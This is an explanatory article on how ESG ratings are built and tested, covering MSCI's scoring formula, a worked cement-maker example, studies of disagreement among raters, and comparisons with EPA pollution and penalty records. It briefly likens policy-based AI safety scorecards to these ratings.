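# ESG ratings as a precedent for AI safety scorecards: when scores for practice diverge from real-world impact

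## What ESG ratings are and how they are built

An ESG rating is a score or letter grade that an outside firm gives a company for its environmental, social and governance record. The environmental part covers issues such as carbon emissions and water use, the social part covers issues such as workplace injuries and product safety, and the governance part covers the board, executive pay, accounting and business ethics. Investors buy the ratings to compare companies on issues that financial accounts mostly leave out.

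### Who issues the ratings and who buys them

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon, 2020) dates ESG rating to the 1980s. Vigeo Eiris opened in France in 1983, and Kinder, Lydenberg & Domini (KLD) in the United States in 1988. Their early clients were a specialised group that included faith-based organisations. As demand grew, large financial data firms bought the early raters. MSCI, best known for its stock indexes, acquired KLD in 2010, and S&P Global bought RobecoSAM in 2019. The research firm Morningstar now owns Sustainalytics. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) sells the ratings formerly called Refinitiv and, before that, Asset4.

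BloombergQuint counted more than 160 providers of ESG ratings or data, with MSCI alone receiving about 40% of what investors spend on them. Trellis describes ratings in three formats: letter grades that resemble credit ratings, school-style grades and scores out of 100.

MSCI's product page, *ESG Ratings*, lists pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, endowments and asset managers as users, and puts the ratings' coverage at more than 17,000 issuers. These investors use the ratings to pick holdings, watch for risks, decide which companies to press for changes, and report to their own clients. MSCI also rates funds by averaging the ratings of their holdings (MSCI, 2026), so a company's rating can reach savers who have never looked it up. Academics also use the ratings as data.

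Credit ratings have a fairly clear target, the probability that a borrower defaults. Berg and colleagues point out that ESG performance has no similarly clear definition, and that part of what a rater sells is its own interpretation of the term.

### From raw data to a letter

MSCI publishes its method in enough detail for a reader to compute a score by hand. This account follows MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024), with later changes noted where they matter.

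MSCI begins by choosing topics for each company from a list of 33, which it calls Key Issues. Six concern governance and apply to every company. MSCI assigns each company two to seven of the other 27, depending mainly on its industry.

For each environmental or social topic that poses a risk, MSCI then produces two scores from 0 to 10. The exposure score reflects how much risk comes with the company's lines of business and locations. For example, underground coal mining kills 0.45 workers per 1,000 employees and surface coal mining 0.13, so an underground operator starts with higher exposure on health and safety. The management score reflects what the company does about the risk. It is based on indicators, the individual items that a rater scores, such as having an emissions target. On most topics, MSCI gives equal weight to practices (policies, programmes, targets) and performance (such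 as injury rates and emissions). It then subtracts up to five points for controversies, meaning alleged harms such as a spill or a lawsuit.

The data come from different places, and MSCI fills gaps in different ways.

| Kind of data | Main source | When the company discloses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Company financial reports, combined with government and academic statistics | Seldom a problem, because financial reporting is standard |
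| Policies, programmes and targets | The company's own public disclosures | MSCI assumes some policies do not exist, but may credit firms in highly regulated markets with a basic standard |
| Performance | Company reports, with some estimates from industry averages | A below-average score, for example 3 out of 10 on injury rates |
| Controversies | Media searches and other outside sources | Company disclosure is not the starting point |
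| Governance | Annual reports and shareholder-meeting documents | MSCI assumes that an undisclosed policy does not exist |

A short formula combines the two scores for a risk topic:

Key Issue score = 7 − (exposure − management)

MSCI treats any exposure below 2 as 2 and limits the score to between 0 and 10. A company with more exposure needs better management to earn the same score, and one with an exposure of 10 cannot score above 7.

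In slides for clients, MSCI (2026) gave an example of a privacy and data security score for a US consumer electronics company. Ten indicators, including the scope of the data protection policy, the scope of staff training and the frequency of security audits, have a weighted average of 9.0. A controversy deduction of 1.3 lowers this to a management score of 7.7. With exposure at 8.5, the topic score is 7 − (8.5 − 7.7) = 6.2. None of the ten indicators measures the number of breaches or of people whose data leaked, so what happened to customers affects the score only through the controversy deduction.

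A practice score is built mainly from policies, disclosures and procedures. An outcome indicator records what happened, such as tonnes emitted, fines paid or workers injured. MSCI (2020) listed 150 metrics on policies and programmes and 20 on performance. This ratio somewhat overstates the emphasis on practice, because on most topics the few performance metrics together carried as much weight as the many practice metrics.

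Each environmental or social topic is then given a weight, typically 5% to 30% of the rating, and governance counts for at least 33%. A topic gets more weight the more the industry contributes to the harm and the sooner the risk could materialise. A topic with a large contribution and a horizon under two years gets three times the weight of one with a small contribution and a horizon of five years or more.

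MSCI then rescales the weighted average between a low and a high benchmark for the company's industry. It divides the resulting 0-to-10 scale into seven equal bands, from CCC at the bottom through B, BB, BBB, A and AA to AAA. In certain cases, a committee can modify the score before the letter rating is assigned. Because of the rescaling, a AAA rating for a cement maker means that it scores well compared with other makers of construction materials, not that cement is a clean business.

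MSCI replaced this version of its model on 23 March 2026. According to MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026), the new version scores quantitative performance by a standard method, weights each indicator separately, and adds a small buffer around each band so that companies near a boundary change letter rating less often. In simulations before the switch, 37% of issuers changed letter rating. MSCI attributed 26 percentage points of that to the new model and 11 to new data.

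### Four links from a policy to the world

A company's policies, practices, measured outcomes and impact are easy to confuse. A policy is a written commitment, and a practice is what the company's staff and machines do. A measured outcome is a record of what happened, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. Impact is the difference the company makes to the world, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

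A hypothetical cement maker produces 10 million tonnes of cement a year and emits 0.65 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, or 6.5 million tonnes in all. Its exposure score on carbon is 9, and carbon counts for 25% of its rating. (MSCI reported that climate topics carried substantial weight for cement makers in 2021.) The other topics contribute a constant 4.1 points, and the industry benchmarks are 3 and 7.

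At the start, the company scores 3 on carbon practices and 4 on carbon performance, so its management score is 3.5. The formula gives 7 − (9 − 3.5) = 1.5 for carbon. Adding 4.1 to a quarter of that gives about 4.5. This is a little more than a third of the way from 3 to 7, so the adjusted score is 3.7 and the grade is BB.

In the first year, the company adopts a target for 2035 and puts a board committee in charge of it, but changes nothing at the kilns. In the second year, it starts a programme to burn waste instead of coal and to replace some of its clinker, the kiln product responsible for most of cement's emissions, with slag. As a result, emissions fall to 0.60 tonnes per tonne of cement in the third year. Sales grow throughout this period.

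| | Practices | Performance | Carbon score | Adjusted score | Grade | Cement (million tonnes) | Emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.7 | BB | 10.0 | 6.50 |
| Year 1, policy | 6 | 4 | 3.0 | 4.6 | BBB | 10.4 | 6.76 |
| Year 2, practice | 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 5.3 | BBB | 11.0 | 7.15 |
| Year 3, outcome | 8 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.9 | A | 12.0 | 7.20 |

The company has risen two grades while its emissions have increased by 11%. More than two thirds of the gain in its adjusted score came before any emissions figure improved, and the policy alone was enough to raise it the first grade.

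Even the improvement in year three is in emissions intensity (emissions per unit of output or revenue), not total emissions. Scoring companies on intensity is normal. MSCI's 2026 model grades carbon performance on intensity and its trend, and Sustainalytics' *Issuer Gateway Knowledge Hub* lists carbon intensity, its trend and the clinker ratio among the indicators in its ESG Risk Rating. Intensity is useful for comparing how cleanly companies make a tonne of cement, but warming depends on total emissions. Growth doesn't raise the company's exposure score in this example either, because that score reflects the emissions per dollar of revenue typical of cement production, and the company still makes only cement.

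The company's impact is harder to determine because it depends on what competitors and customers would have done otherwise. Suppose rivals would have made the 2 million extra tonnes of cement themselves, emitting 0.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne. If the company had changed nothing, it would have emitted 6.5 million tonnes and the rivals another 1.5 million, for a total of 8.0 million. The actual figure is 7.2 million, so the company's changes cut the world's emissions by 0.8 million tonnes. Now suppose the extra cement went into buildings that nobody would otherwise have put up. Then the company's changes added 0.7 million tonnes. The net effect is zero if a little under half of the extra cement displaced the rivals' product. Nobody can tell from the company's rating or its own reports which case is true.

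### Financial and impact materiality

A rating can't fairly be faulted for missing something its maker never set out to measure. Financial materiality concerns how the world's problems may affect a company's finances, while impact materiality concerns the company's own effects on the world. For the cement maker, a future carbon tax falls under the first and the warming caused by its kilns falls under the second. The two are more closely linked where governments charge for emissions than where emitting is free.

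MSCI describes its ratings as an opinion of how companies manage "financially relevant sustainability risks and opportunities", which it defines as issues that may bring the company losses or benefits. Sustainalytics' *Methodology Abstract ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) similarly links good management of ESG risks to a company's long-term value. Other products have different aims. ISS STOXX's *E&S Disclosure QualityScore* (2026), for example, is designed to grade disclosure and uses only disclosed data.

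When MSCI picks topics, sets weights and scores exposure, it considers how much damage an industry does to the world, but it treats that damage as a sign of future costs to the company.

Simpson, Rathi and Kishan made this their main criticism in *The ESG Mirage* (2021), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation. MSCI's chief executive, Henry Fernandez, conceded in an interview with them that ordinary investors do not realise the ratings measure risk to a company rather than its impact on the world ("No, they for sure don't understand that"). He added that many portfolio managers do not fully grasp it either (quoted in Olsen, *Gauging 'the risk the world poses to a company'*). The investigation also gives a real example like the cement maker. It put McDonald's emissions at 54 million tons in 2019, up about 7% in four years (reproduced in Roblog, *The ESG Mirage*, 2022). MSCI upgraded the company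 in April 2021, which need not have been a miscalculation, because the rating measures financial risk.

MSCI's own documents support its defence that it measures what it says it measures. But that defence doesn't help people who buy a highly rated fund believing its companies do less damage, and according to Fernandez, there are many such people.

### Reliability and validity

These complaints concern two different properties, which measurement researchers call reliability and validity. Reliability is whether measurements agree with each other, and validity is whether they measure what they are meant to measure.

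A rating can be reliable without being valid. If five raters all reward the cement maker for the new target in its sustainability report, their ratings will agree but will be a poor guide to its emissions. When raters disagree, they cannot all be measuring the same thing accurately, though each might be measuring something different fairly well. ESG raters disagree considerably. Berg and colleagues compared six of them and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings.

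Whether an ESG rating is valid also depends on what it is used for. MSCI reports that its top-rated companies in developed markets outperformed lower-rated ones over the 17 years to the end of 2023. That is the right sort of evidence for a rating of financial resilience, but it has no bearing on whether those companies pollute less. Checking that requires comparing the ratings with pollution records.

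The same questions now apply to AI scorecards, which publicly grade AI developers on safety or transparency. Several organisations publish them, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that produces the AI Safety Index. The grades are based largely on policies and disclosures, such as whether a developer has a whistleblower policy or has published a safety framework, its plan for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. A reader who takes a good grade to mean that a developer's models are safe makes the same unsupported inference as an investor who sees the cement maker's A and assumes that the company's emissions are falling.

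## How far ESG raters disagree, and why

Berg and colleagues compared six raters: Sustainalytics, S&P Global, Refinitiv, MSCI, KLD and Moody's ESG (formerly Vigeo Eiris). A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. The correlations for the 15 pairs averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with Sustainalytics and Moody's the closest match. The raters agreed most on environmental matters (0.53 on average), less on social ones (0.42) and least on governance (0.30).

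The comparison covered 924 companies that all six raters had rated in 2014. The authors chose that year because it gave them the largest common sample that included KLD, whose data most earlier academic studies had used. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a single measure of agreement among all six raters, and got 0.55. By convention, researchers want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions from ratings.

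An investor could find a company in Sustainalytics' top tenth rated below average by another agency. In a 2020 draft, Berg and colleagues reported that only 15 of the 924 companies were in the top fifth of all six ratings. Perfect agreement would have put 184 there. Random scoring would almost certainly have put none there, so the ratings agree more than chance would explain. All six raters scored Heineken high and Intuitive Surgical, a maker of surgical robots, low, but they disagreed widely on Intel, AT&T and Philip Morris. Berg and colleagues found no sector or region where disagreement was concentrated.

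Chatterji, Durand and colleagues (2016), in *Do ratings of firms converge?*, had already documented such disagreement and given two reasons for it: raters choose different things to measure, and they measure the same things inconsistently. The researchers had only a small part of the raters' underlying indicators, so they could not tell how much each reason contributed. That matters for fixing the problem, because clearer definitions would help a lot if raters differ mainly in their definitions, but much less if they differ on the facts.

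### How a ranking can flip

Suppose two raters score three hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, from 0 to 10 on each topic and add up the points. Alder keeps its staff for years but faces many lawsuits over working conditions. Cedar loses staff quickly but rarely ends up in court.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour practices, judged by staff turnover | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Labour practices, judged by lawsuits | 3 | 6 | 8 |
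| Water use | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Lobbying | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Rater One: turnover + water | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Rater Two with a wider scope: turnover + water + lobbying | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Rater Two with a different measure: lawsuits + water | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Rater One puts Alder first and Cedar last. If Rater Two uses the same scores but also covers lobbying, the order reverses. This is scope divergence, and a buyer who doesn't care about lobbying can recover Rater One's order by subtracting the lobbying points.

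The order also reverses if Rater Two ignores lobbying but judges labour practices by lawsuits, which is an example of measurement divergence. To reconcile the scores, a buyer has to work out whether turnover or lawsuits are better evidence of how a company treats its workers. Adjusting the totals won't help, because both raters now cover the same two topics and weight them equally.

The remaining possible reason is weight divergence, where raters differ on how much each category counts. On Rater One's scores, Cedar would come first if water counted four times as much as labour (32 points, against 31 for Alder and 30 for Birch).

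### Splitting the disagreement into three parts

Real ratings differ in all three ways at once, and they have different structures. Moody's had 38 indicators and Refinitiv 282. To compare the ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 indicators from the six raters into 64 categories, creating a category whenever indicators from at least two raters described the same attribute. The water category, for example, holds 11 indicators, including Refinitiv's on water recycling and MSCI's on managing water stress. Only ten categories had indicators from all six raters. The greenhouse gas emissions category had indicators from only four.

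The paper then averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score, and used a regression to find the non-negative weights that best reproduced each rater's published rating from those scores. The weighted scores explained 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and at least 90% for each of the other raters.

With scores and weights in hand, they could split the gap between any two raters, A and B, for any company:

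Gap = scope + measurement + weight

- Scope = (A's scores × A's weights, on categories only A covers) − (B's scores × B's weights, on categories only B covers)
- Measurement = (A's scores − B's scores) × one common set of weights, on categories both cover
- Weight = the rest of the gap, which arises because A and B weight the shared categories differently

The 2020 draft reports that Refinitiv rated the mining company Barrick Gold 0.52 standard deviations above average, while KLD rated it 1.10 below. Measurement accounted for 0.77 of the 1.60 gap between the reconstructed ratings, weight for 0.42 and scope for 0.41. The raters' different views of executive pay alone made up about a third of the gap.

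"Aggregate Confusion" moves from single companies to an overall figure by splitting the variance of these gaps across all 924 companies into three shares. The variance of a sum equals the sum of each part's covariance with the total, so the shares add up to 100%. A share can be negative when one source of divergence tends to offset another.

| Pair of raters | Measurement | Scope | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
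| Average of all 15 pairs | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Moody's and Refinitiv | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| KLD and MSCI | 17% | 81% | 3% |
| Average of the ten pairs without MSCI | 67% | 23% | 10% |

KLD and MSCI had the same owner and probably used much the same data, which would explain why they differed mainly in what they covered. Including MSCI also raises scope's share of the overall disagreement, because its exposure scores have no counterpart at the other raters and so count as a difference in scope. Among the other five raters, measurement accounts for about two thirds of the disagreement.

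Readers may also see different figures in MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely*, which describes an earlier draft that covered five raters and excluded MSCI. In that draft, the average correlation between raters was 0.61, and measurement accounted for 50.1% of the disagreement, scope for 36.7% and weight for 13.2%.

Measurement's 56% share of the disagreement held up with data from 2017, and it rose to 60% when the paper's categories were replaced with 26 broader ones from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which sets disclosure standards. But in an alternative method based on regressions, scope mattered as much as measurement. The split also depends on how finely the indicators are sorted. If only identical indicators counted as measuring the same thing, all of the disagreement would be about scope. The most robust result is that weights play a small role, which is unfortunate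 because they are the easiest thing to change.

Some measurement divergence is hard to excuse, however the indicators are sorted. Whether the same person serves as chief executive and chair of the board is a matter of public record, yet the raters' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.59. The correlation was 0.30 for health and safety and 0.04 for taxes. On lobbying and on indigenous rights, some pairs of raters had negative correlations, meaning that companies one rater scored well tended to score badly with the other. Raters agree less on water (0.36) and energy (0.38) than on the environmental dimension as a whole because errors partly cancel when raters add categories together.

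Greenhouse gas policies had more influence on the overall rating than greenhouse gas emissions did at both Sustainalytics (estimated weights of 0.086 and 0.048) and Refinitiv (0.047 and 0.002). Three raters had an indicator for environmental fines, and its estimated weight was zero for all three. These are statistical estimates of what moved the ratings in 2014, and the raters' official weights may have been different. Still, they suggest that a company's record of fines did not help predict its overall rating once the other categories were taken into account.

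### The rater effect

Measurement divergence would be less of a worry if it were random, because a buyer could average several raters and expect the errors to cancel. Berg and colleagues tested for a pattern by measuring how much of the variation in category scores different factors could explain.

They began with a regression whose only input was the company each score belongs to. It explains 22% of the variation, because some companies do better than others with most raters and in most categories. Adding a term for each combination of company and rater raises this to 38%. They then repeated the step with a model that allows a company to be good on water and bad on labour, for example. That model explains 47%, and adding the company-rater terms raises this to 62%. So about 15% of the variation comes from the rater effect, also known as the halo effect, in which particular raters score particular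 companies high or low across the board.

In another test, a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the variation in S&P Global's overall ratings, but only 13% in MSCI's. This is weaker evidence of a halo effect than the regressions, because well-run companies may really do well on many topics at once. The regressions don't have that problem, since a company that is good at everything should look good to every rater.

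The study doesn't establish what causes the effect. Raters may assign analysts to companies instead of topics, so an analyst's admiration for a company could influence its scores in several categories. In conversation with the researchers, S&P Global suggested another explanation, that some raters won't give a company a good score on an indicator if it left the matching question in their questionnaire blank, whatever its actual performance. If so, the effect could arise without analyst bias and would partly reflect which companies fill in which questionnaires.

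Averaging raters' scores is a less reliable way to resolve their disagreement than it seems. *Peer Group Matters* (2026) finds that raters agree no more about whole industries than about individual companies. If they disagreed only because of random mistakes about individual companies, those mistakes should cancel out in industry averages, and the raters should agree more.

### More disclosure, more disagreement

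Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that the more a company disclosed about its environmental, social and governance record, the more its raters disagreed. Having companies publish more so that raters have less to guess may therefore increase disagreement.

According to a 2019 draft, Christensen and colleagues used ratings of 5,637 companies by MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters (later Refinitiv) from 2004 to 2016, along with Bloomberg's score for how much each company discloses. Raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, but large or controversial companies might both disclose more and divide opinion more. The researchers therefore also compared each company with itself over time, and the relationship held. They then looked at countries and stock exchanges that made disclosure compulsory at different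 dates. After the rules came in, disagreement about the affected companies tended to grow relative to disagreement about companies elsewhere, which is fairly good evidence that disclosure itself increases disagreement.

Their explanation is that raters treat missing information in similar ways. If a company says nothing about an issue that matters in its industry, each rater is likely to mark it down, or to fill in the industry average if few companies in the industry report on the issue. Once the company publishes its rate of workplace injuries, raters have to decide whether that rate is good, and they have no settled rules for doing so.

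The effect was strongest for environmental and social matters. The authors attribute this to a broad consensus on what good governance looks like, but that explanation fits poorly with the six-rater study, where the correlation on governance was 0.30, the lowest of the three dimensions.

The published paper also reports that raters disagreed more about outcomes than about policies, and that disclosure appeared to increase disagreement more for outcomes. Raters can agree more easily on whether a safety policy exists than on how to judge a company by its injury rate. A rater that moved from policies to outcome indicators might therefore agree less with its competitors while giving its customers more of what they want to know.

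### Why credit raters agree

Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's have a correlation of about 0.99, compared with an average of 0.54 for ESG ratings. The credit rating figure is only a rough benchmark, because Berg and colleagues calculated it by converting letter grades from a 1998 study into numbers, but the gap is too large for that imprecision to matter much.

The main reason is that credit raters all try to predict default, which everyone can observe. Kumar, Hiremath and colleagues, in a commentary for the London School of Economics' Grantham Research Institute, point out that this lets raters test old ratings against what happened. If a rater's top-graded companies default as often as those three grades lower, it has good reason to change its method. Raters that keep correcting their methods against the same event should move towards similar ratings, even if they started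 with different theories. Credit raters also work from financial accounts, which companies prepare under standards developed over a century.

No single event can show whether a company's overall ESG rating was right. A company can have a bad spill at one factory in a year when it treats workers well and cuts emissions, and no fact determines what overall score it deserves. Raters could check parts of a rating against records of pollution or legal violations, but they would still have to decide how to combine the parts.

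Conflicts of interest don't explain why credit raters agree with each other more than ESG raters do. Borrowers usually pay for their own credit ratings and can shop around for a favourable one, whereas investors paid for the ESG ratings in the six-rater study.

Raters can agree on what they are measuring and still be wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the leading credit raters all assessed default risk, and they agreed on AAA grades for many mortgage securities that later proved nearly worthless. Because the grades were about default risk, people could see from the number of defaults that the raters had been wrong.

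### Raters may be answering different questions

Kumar and colleagues defend the disagreement, arguing that raters measure different things for different customers and that variety lets investors find a rating that fits their concerns. One investor wants to avoid tobacco and weapons, another wants to know how climate change will affect a company's value, and a third wants to know how the company affects the climate, so a single rating could not serve all three.

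This defence works well for differences in scope and weight. The six-rater study also accepts it there, and says a variety of opinions may even be desirable. But those differences made up 44% of the disagreement. The defence works less well for the other 56%, which came from raters giving different scores on what was nominally the same topic.

Part of that 56% may still arise because raters mean different things by the same category. Some of the study's categories are broad. The supply chain category, for instance, includes 21 indicators from Sustainalytics and three from S&P Global, and the two raters could score it differently because they define it differently. In the example of Alder and Cedar, a rater that counts lawsuits might say it cares about legal compliance, while one that looks at turnover might say it cares about whether people like working there. Different definitions don't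 explain why raters disagree about who chairs the board.

The defence also assumes that customers know what each rater is trying to measure. Many don't, if MSCI's chief executive is right that ordinary investors misunderstand what his company's ratings measure.

### The signal in noisy scores

Ratings can be useful even when they disagree. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022) treats each rating as a mixture of a company's true ESG performance and noise. The noise makes the link between ESG performance and anything else look weaker than it is, just as an erratic thermometer would make the link between temperature and ice cream sales look weaker.

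To correct for this noise, they predict one rater's scores from its competitors' scores, which keeps what the raters have in common and discards most of what is peculiar to one of them. They then test whether this common part is related to stock returns. The estimated relationship was typically 2.1 times as strong as with the raw scores. Under the textbook assumptions about measurement error, that would mean a little under half of the variation in a rating is signal. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023), a policy article that draws on this research, gives a higher estimate of the noise, at more than 60% of the score.

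The ratings therefore contain some real information, and the raw scores understate its connection with returns. However, the correction works only if the raters' errors are independent. If every rater gives extra credit for a long sustainability report, the correction will count that shared habit as signal. Stock returns also can test only whether the ratings capture financially material information.

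### The case against standard ratings

*The Signal in the Noise* argues that regulators should not try to end the disagreement by requiring every rater to use the same method. A standard would lock in an imperfect measure, leave raters with no reason to look for better ones and give companies a fixed target to manipulate. In the article's example, a regulator judges discrimination by the share of managers from disadvantaged groups, and a company could reach the right share while still mistreating members of those groups.

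Its second objection is that no single set of weights can represent what everyone cares about. The objection draws on an 18th-century paradox of the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose one person ranks climate above discrimination above poverty, a second ranks discrimination above poverty above climate, and a third ranks poverty above climate above discrimination. In majority votes, climate beats discrimination and discrimination beats poverty, but poverty beats climate, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each person does.

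Any fixed formula also implies trade-offs that few people would endorse. Because ESG ratings behave almost like weighted sums, one could calculate how many more tonnes of carbon dioxide a company could emit without lowering its score if it added one more woman to its board.

The authors want regulators to standardise what companies disclose, and to require raters to publish their methods and report results in the same categories so that customers can compare them. They expect that raters would then differ in their opinions but agree on the facts. Kumar and colleagues also want regulators to concentrate on disclosure. They report that when India introduced strict licensing for raters, several established global firms left the market.

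The finding that disclosure increases disagreement is a problem for this plan, though perhaps not a decisive one. Christensen and colleagues studied rules that made companies publish more, which is different from making them all publish the same figures in the same units. Standard figures should at least stop raters from disagreeing about what a company's injury rate is, but raters would still have to decide what rate counts as good.

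### Agreement is not accuracy

Even a correlation of 0.99 between raters would not show that their scores reflect how companies behave. The highest agreement on any category in the six-rater study, 0.92 between Sustainalytics and Refinitiv, was on membership of the UN Global Compact, which companies join by pledging to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The raters could agree because they only had to look up a list of names, which reliably shows who has signed but gives little information about how they behave.

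Raters can also agree because they use the same source. KLD and MSCI, which belonged to the same company, had the highest average correlation across categories of any pair, at 0.69. The problem is wider for carbon data. According to *The Signal in the Noise*, about 80% of the data firm Trucost's figures for emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy are estimates, because many companies don't report. Two raters that buy the same estimate will match perfectly even if it is far off.

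Raters can all reach the same wrong answer from a correctly reported figure. The same article describes a hypothetical small town in Oregon that gets all of its electricity from a one-megawatt hydroelectric plant. Amazon builds a data centre nearby and buys the plant's entire output, so the town has to switch to coal power. Under normal accounting rules, Amazon reports zero emissions for the site. Every rater that relies on the report would record the data centre as clean, though building it added a megawatt of demand for coal power. Comparing the ratings would not reveal the mistake, so someone would have to check what the coal plant burned.

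## ESG scores compared with pollution and legal violations

In the United States, researchers can check many companies' ESG ratings against public records. Factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and federal agencies publish the penalties they impose. Studies comparing ratings with these records find that bad marks for past harm are a fairly useful guide to later harm, but good marks for environmental management are a poor one.

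### What regulators miss

Agencies record only the violations that inspectors find. Suppose two companies each break workplace safety rules 100 times a year, and inspectors catch 10 of the breaches at the first company and 30 at the second. The second company would have three times as many recorded violations, so a rater that correctly scored the two alike would appear to be wrong. A rater that based its scores on recorded violations would appear accurate, because its scores would share the bias of the data used to test them.

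Fines are also a crude measure of harm. In *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) put the median penalty for a labour violation at under $20,000. They point out that a worker's death from a violation did not allow the federal workplace safety agency to impose a larger fine. Companies report toxic releases every year whether or not an inspector visits, but adding up the pounds released treats every chemical as equally harmful.

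### KLD's concerns and strengths

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) tested KLD's environmental ratings in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* Their 2007 working paper covers 588 large US companies from 1991 to 2003.

KLD gave each company a yes or no on seven environmental "strengths" and seven "concerns". Several of the strengths recorded practices, while most of the concerns came close to measuring outcomes. For example, a company got the pollution prevention strength if it had notably strong programmes to cut emissions and the use of toxic materials. It got the substantial emissions concern if its plants' legal toxic emissions were among the highest of the companies KLD followed.

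The researchers first found that KLD's concerns summarised past emissions and penalties moderately well. A company whose emissions stayed one standard deviation above average was about 10 percentage points more likely to have the substantial emissions concern than an average emitter of the same size. But KLD missed many of the worst cases. It flagged 53% of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales, and 49% of the 35 with the highest penalties relative to sales. It did better when companies were ranked by totals, flagging 81% of those with the highest emissions and 68% of those with the highest penalties.

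They then used the ratings to predict penalties and spills two years later, comparing companies of similar size in the same industry. For toxic emissions, they used EPA figures published two years after the rating, which describe emissions in the year of the rating.

| Outcome | Sample average | With one more concern | With one more concern and the same past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | – | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
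| Value of penalties | – | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The last column compares companies that had also done equally badly on the same outcome two years earlier. The effects are smaller, especially for emissions, because much of a concern's predictive power comes from heavy polluters tending to remain heavy polluters. Some predictive power remains, so KLD's analysts were picking up something beyond past results on that outcome.

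The strengths had no reliable relationship with any of these outcomes. The estimates were all small and linked each extra strength to slightly more harm. Companies with the pollution prevention strength, which should have been the best predictor, emitted slightly less and spilled slightly less often, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Companies with the strength for environmentally beneficial products had roughly two and a half times the toxic emissions of similar companies without it. This can happen when a company's factory pollutes heavily but makes products that reduce its customers' pollution. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only harms, and so could not credit companies for such benefits.

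The result also doesn't show that pollution programmes fail. A refinery might start a programme and cut its emissions of a chemical from 100 tonnes to 80, while its rivals emit 50 tonnes without one. Having a programme would then be associated with more pollution, even though the programme worked. The researchers also compared companies with the same past emissions, which solves part of this problem but doesn't account for companies that start a programme because they expect their emissions to rise. Whatever the explanation, the strengths don't help investors identify cleaner companies.

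Academic studies have often subtracted KLD's concerns from its strengths to get a net score, which combines an informative number (concerns) with an uninformative one (strengths). A net score one point worse was associated with twice the emissions, while one additional concern was associated with nearly three times the emissions. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns (a correlation of 0.25), so the subtraction often cancelled real warnings. For example, a company with three of each got the same net score of zero as a company with none.

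### Old records predict better than ratings

KLD's ratings added little to what companies' publicly available past records already explained about their emissions and penalties. Industry and company size alone explained 41% of the variation in toxic emissions. Adding all 14 KLD items raised this to 50%, while adding the companies' past environmental records instead raised it to 83%. Adding the KLD items on top of those records gained only another 0.1 percentage points. For the value of penalties, industry and size explained 33% of the variation, rising to 37% with KLD, 45% with past records and 46% with both.

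KLD could have used these records itself. Ratings that only summarised past performance should have predicted about as well as the records did, and any insight into management should have made them more accurate. Chatterji and colleagues relate this to a large body of research showing that simple rules applied to objective records nearly always beat expert judgement, in areas from college admissions to medical diagnosis. Judgement adds noise even when it also adds information. Chatterji and colleagues recommend that raters give past performance much more weight and replace yes-or-no items with graded ones.

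An investor without time to assemble EPA records would still have learned something from KLD's concerns. The study also covers only American facilities, so if a company moved its dirtiest work abroad and KLD marked it down for that, KLD's correct judgement would count as an error.

### Process and outcome

KLD's strengths and concerns might have behaved differently because of some quirk of KLD. Delmas, Etzion and Nairn-Birch (2013), in *Triangulating Environmental Performance*, found a similar division when they combined data from three firms. They used five measures covering 475 large US companies between 2004 and 2007:

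- KLD's total strengths
- KLD's total concerns
- Trucost's estimate of the environmental damage each company caused, in dollars
- a score from the Swiss firm SAM, later RobecoSAM, for the quality of environmental reporting
- a SAM score for eco-efficiency, which compares energy and water use with emissions and waste

They analysed these with principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. The method condenses a long list of measures into a few combined scores. For example, if pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry, and those who do well in French also do well in German, then one mathematics score and one language score will preserve most of the information in the four marks about how pupils differ.

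Across the companies, two combined scores captured 80% of the variation in the five measures. The first had correlations of at least 0.85 with KLD's strengths and both SAM scores, and the second had correlations of at least 0.83 with KLD's concerns and Trucost's damage estimate. The researchers called the first environmental process, meaning what a company does to manage its effects, and the second environmental outcome, meaning the harm itself.

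The method normally forces the combined scores to be uncorrelated, so their lack of correlation is not a finding. But the measures fell into the same two groups when the researchers removed that restriction. Eco-efficiency is an odd member of the process group, since energy use and waste are outcomes. It may be there because SAM gets much of its data from questionnaires, and companies that report well may also fill in questionnaires well.

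On the original measures, companies with better environmental reporting tended to cause more environmental damage, with a correlation of 0.32. Size accounts for much of this, because large companies publish more and pollute more. In the smaller sample that the researchers used for their financial tests, the correlation was 0.25, and the standard adjustment for company size reduces it to about 0.09, which leaves almost no relationship between reporting and damage.

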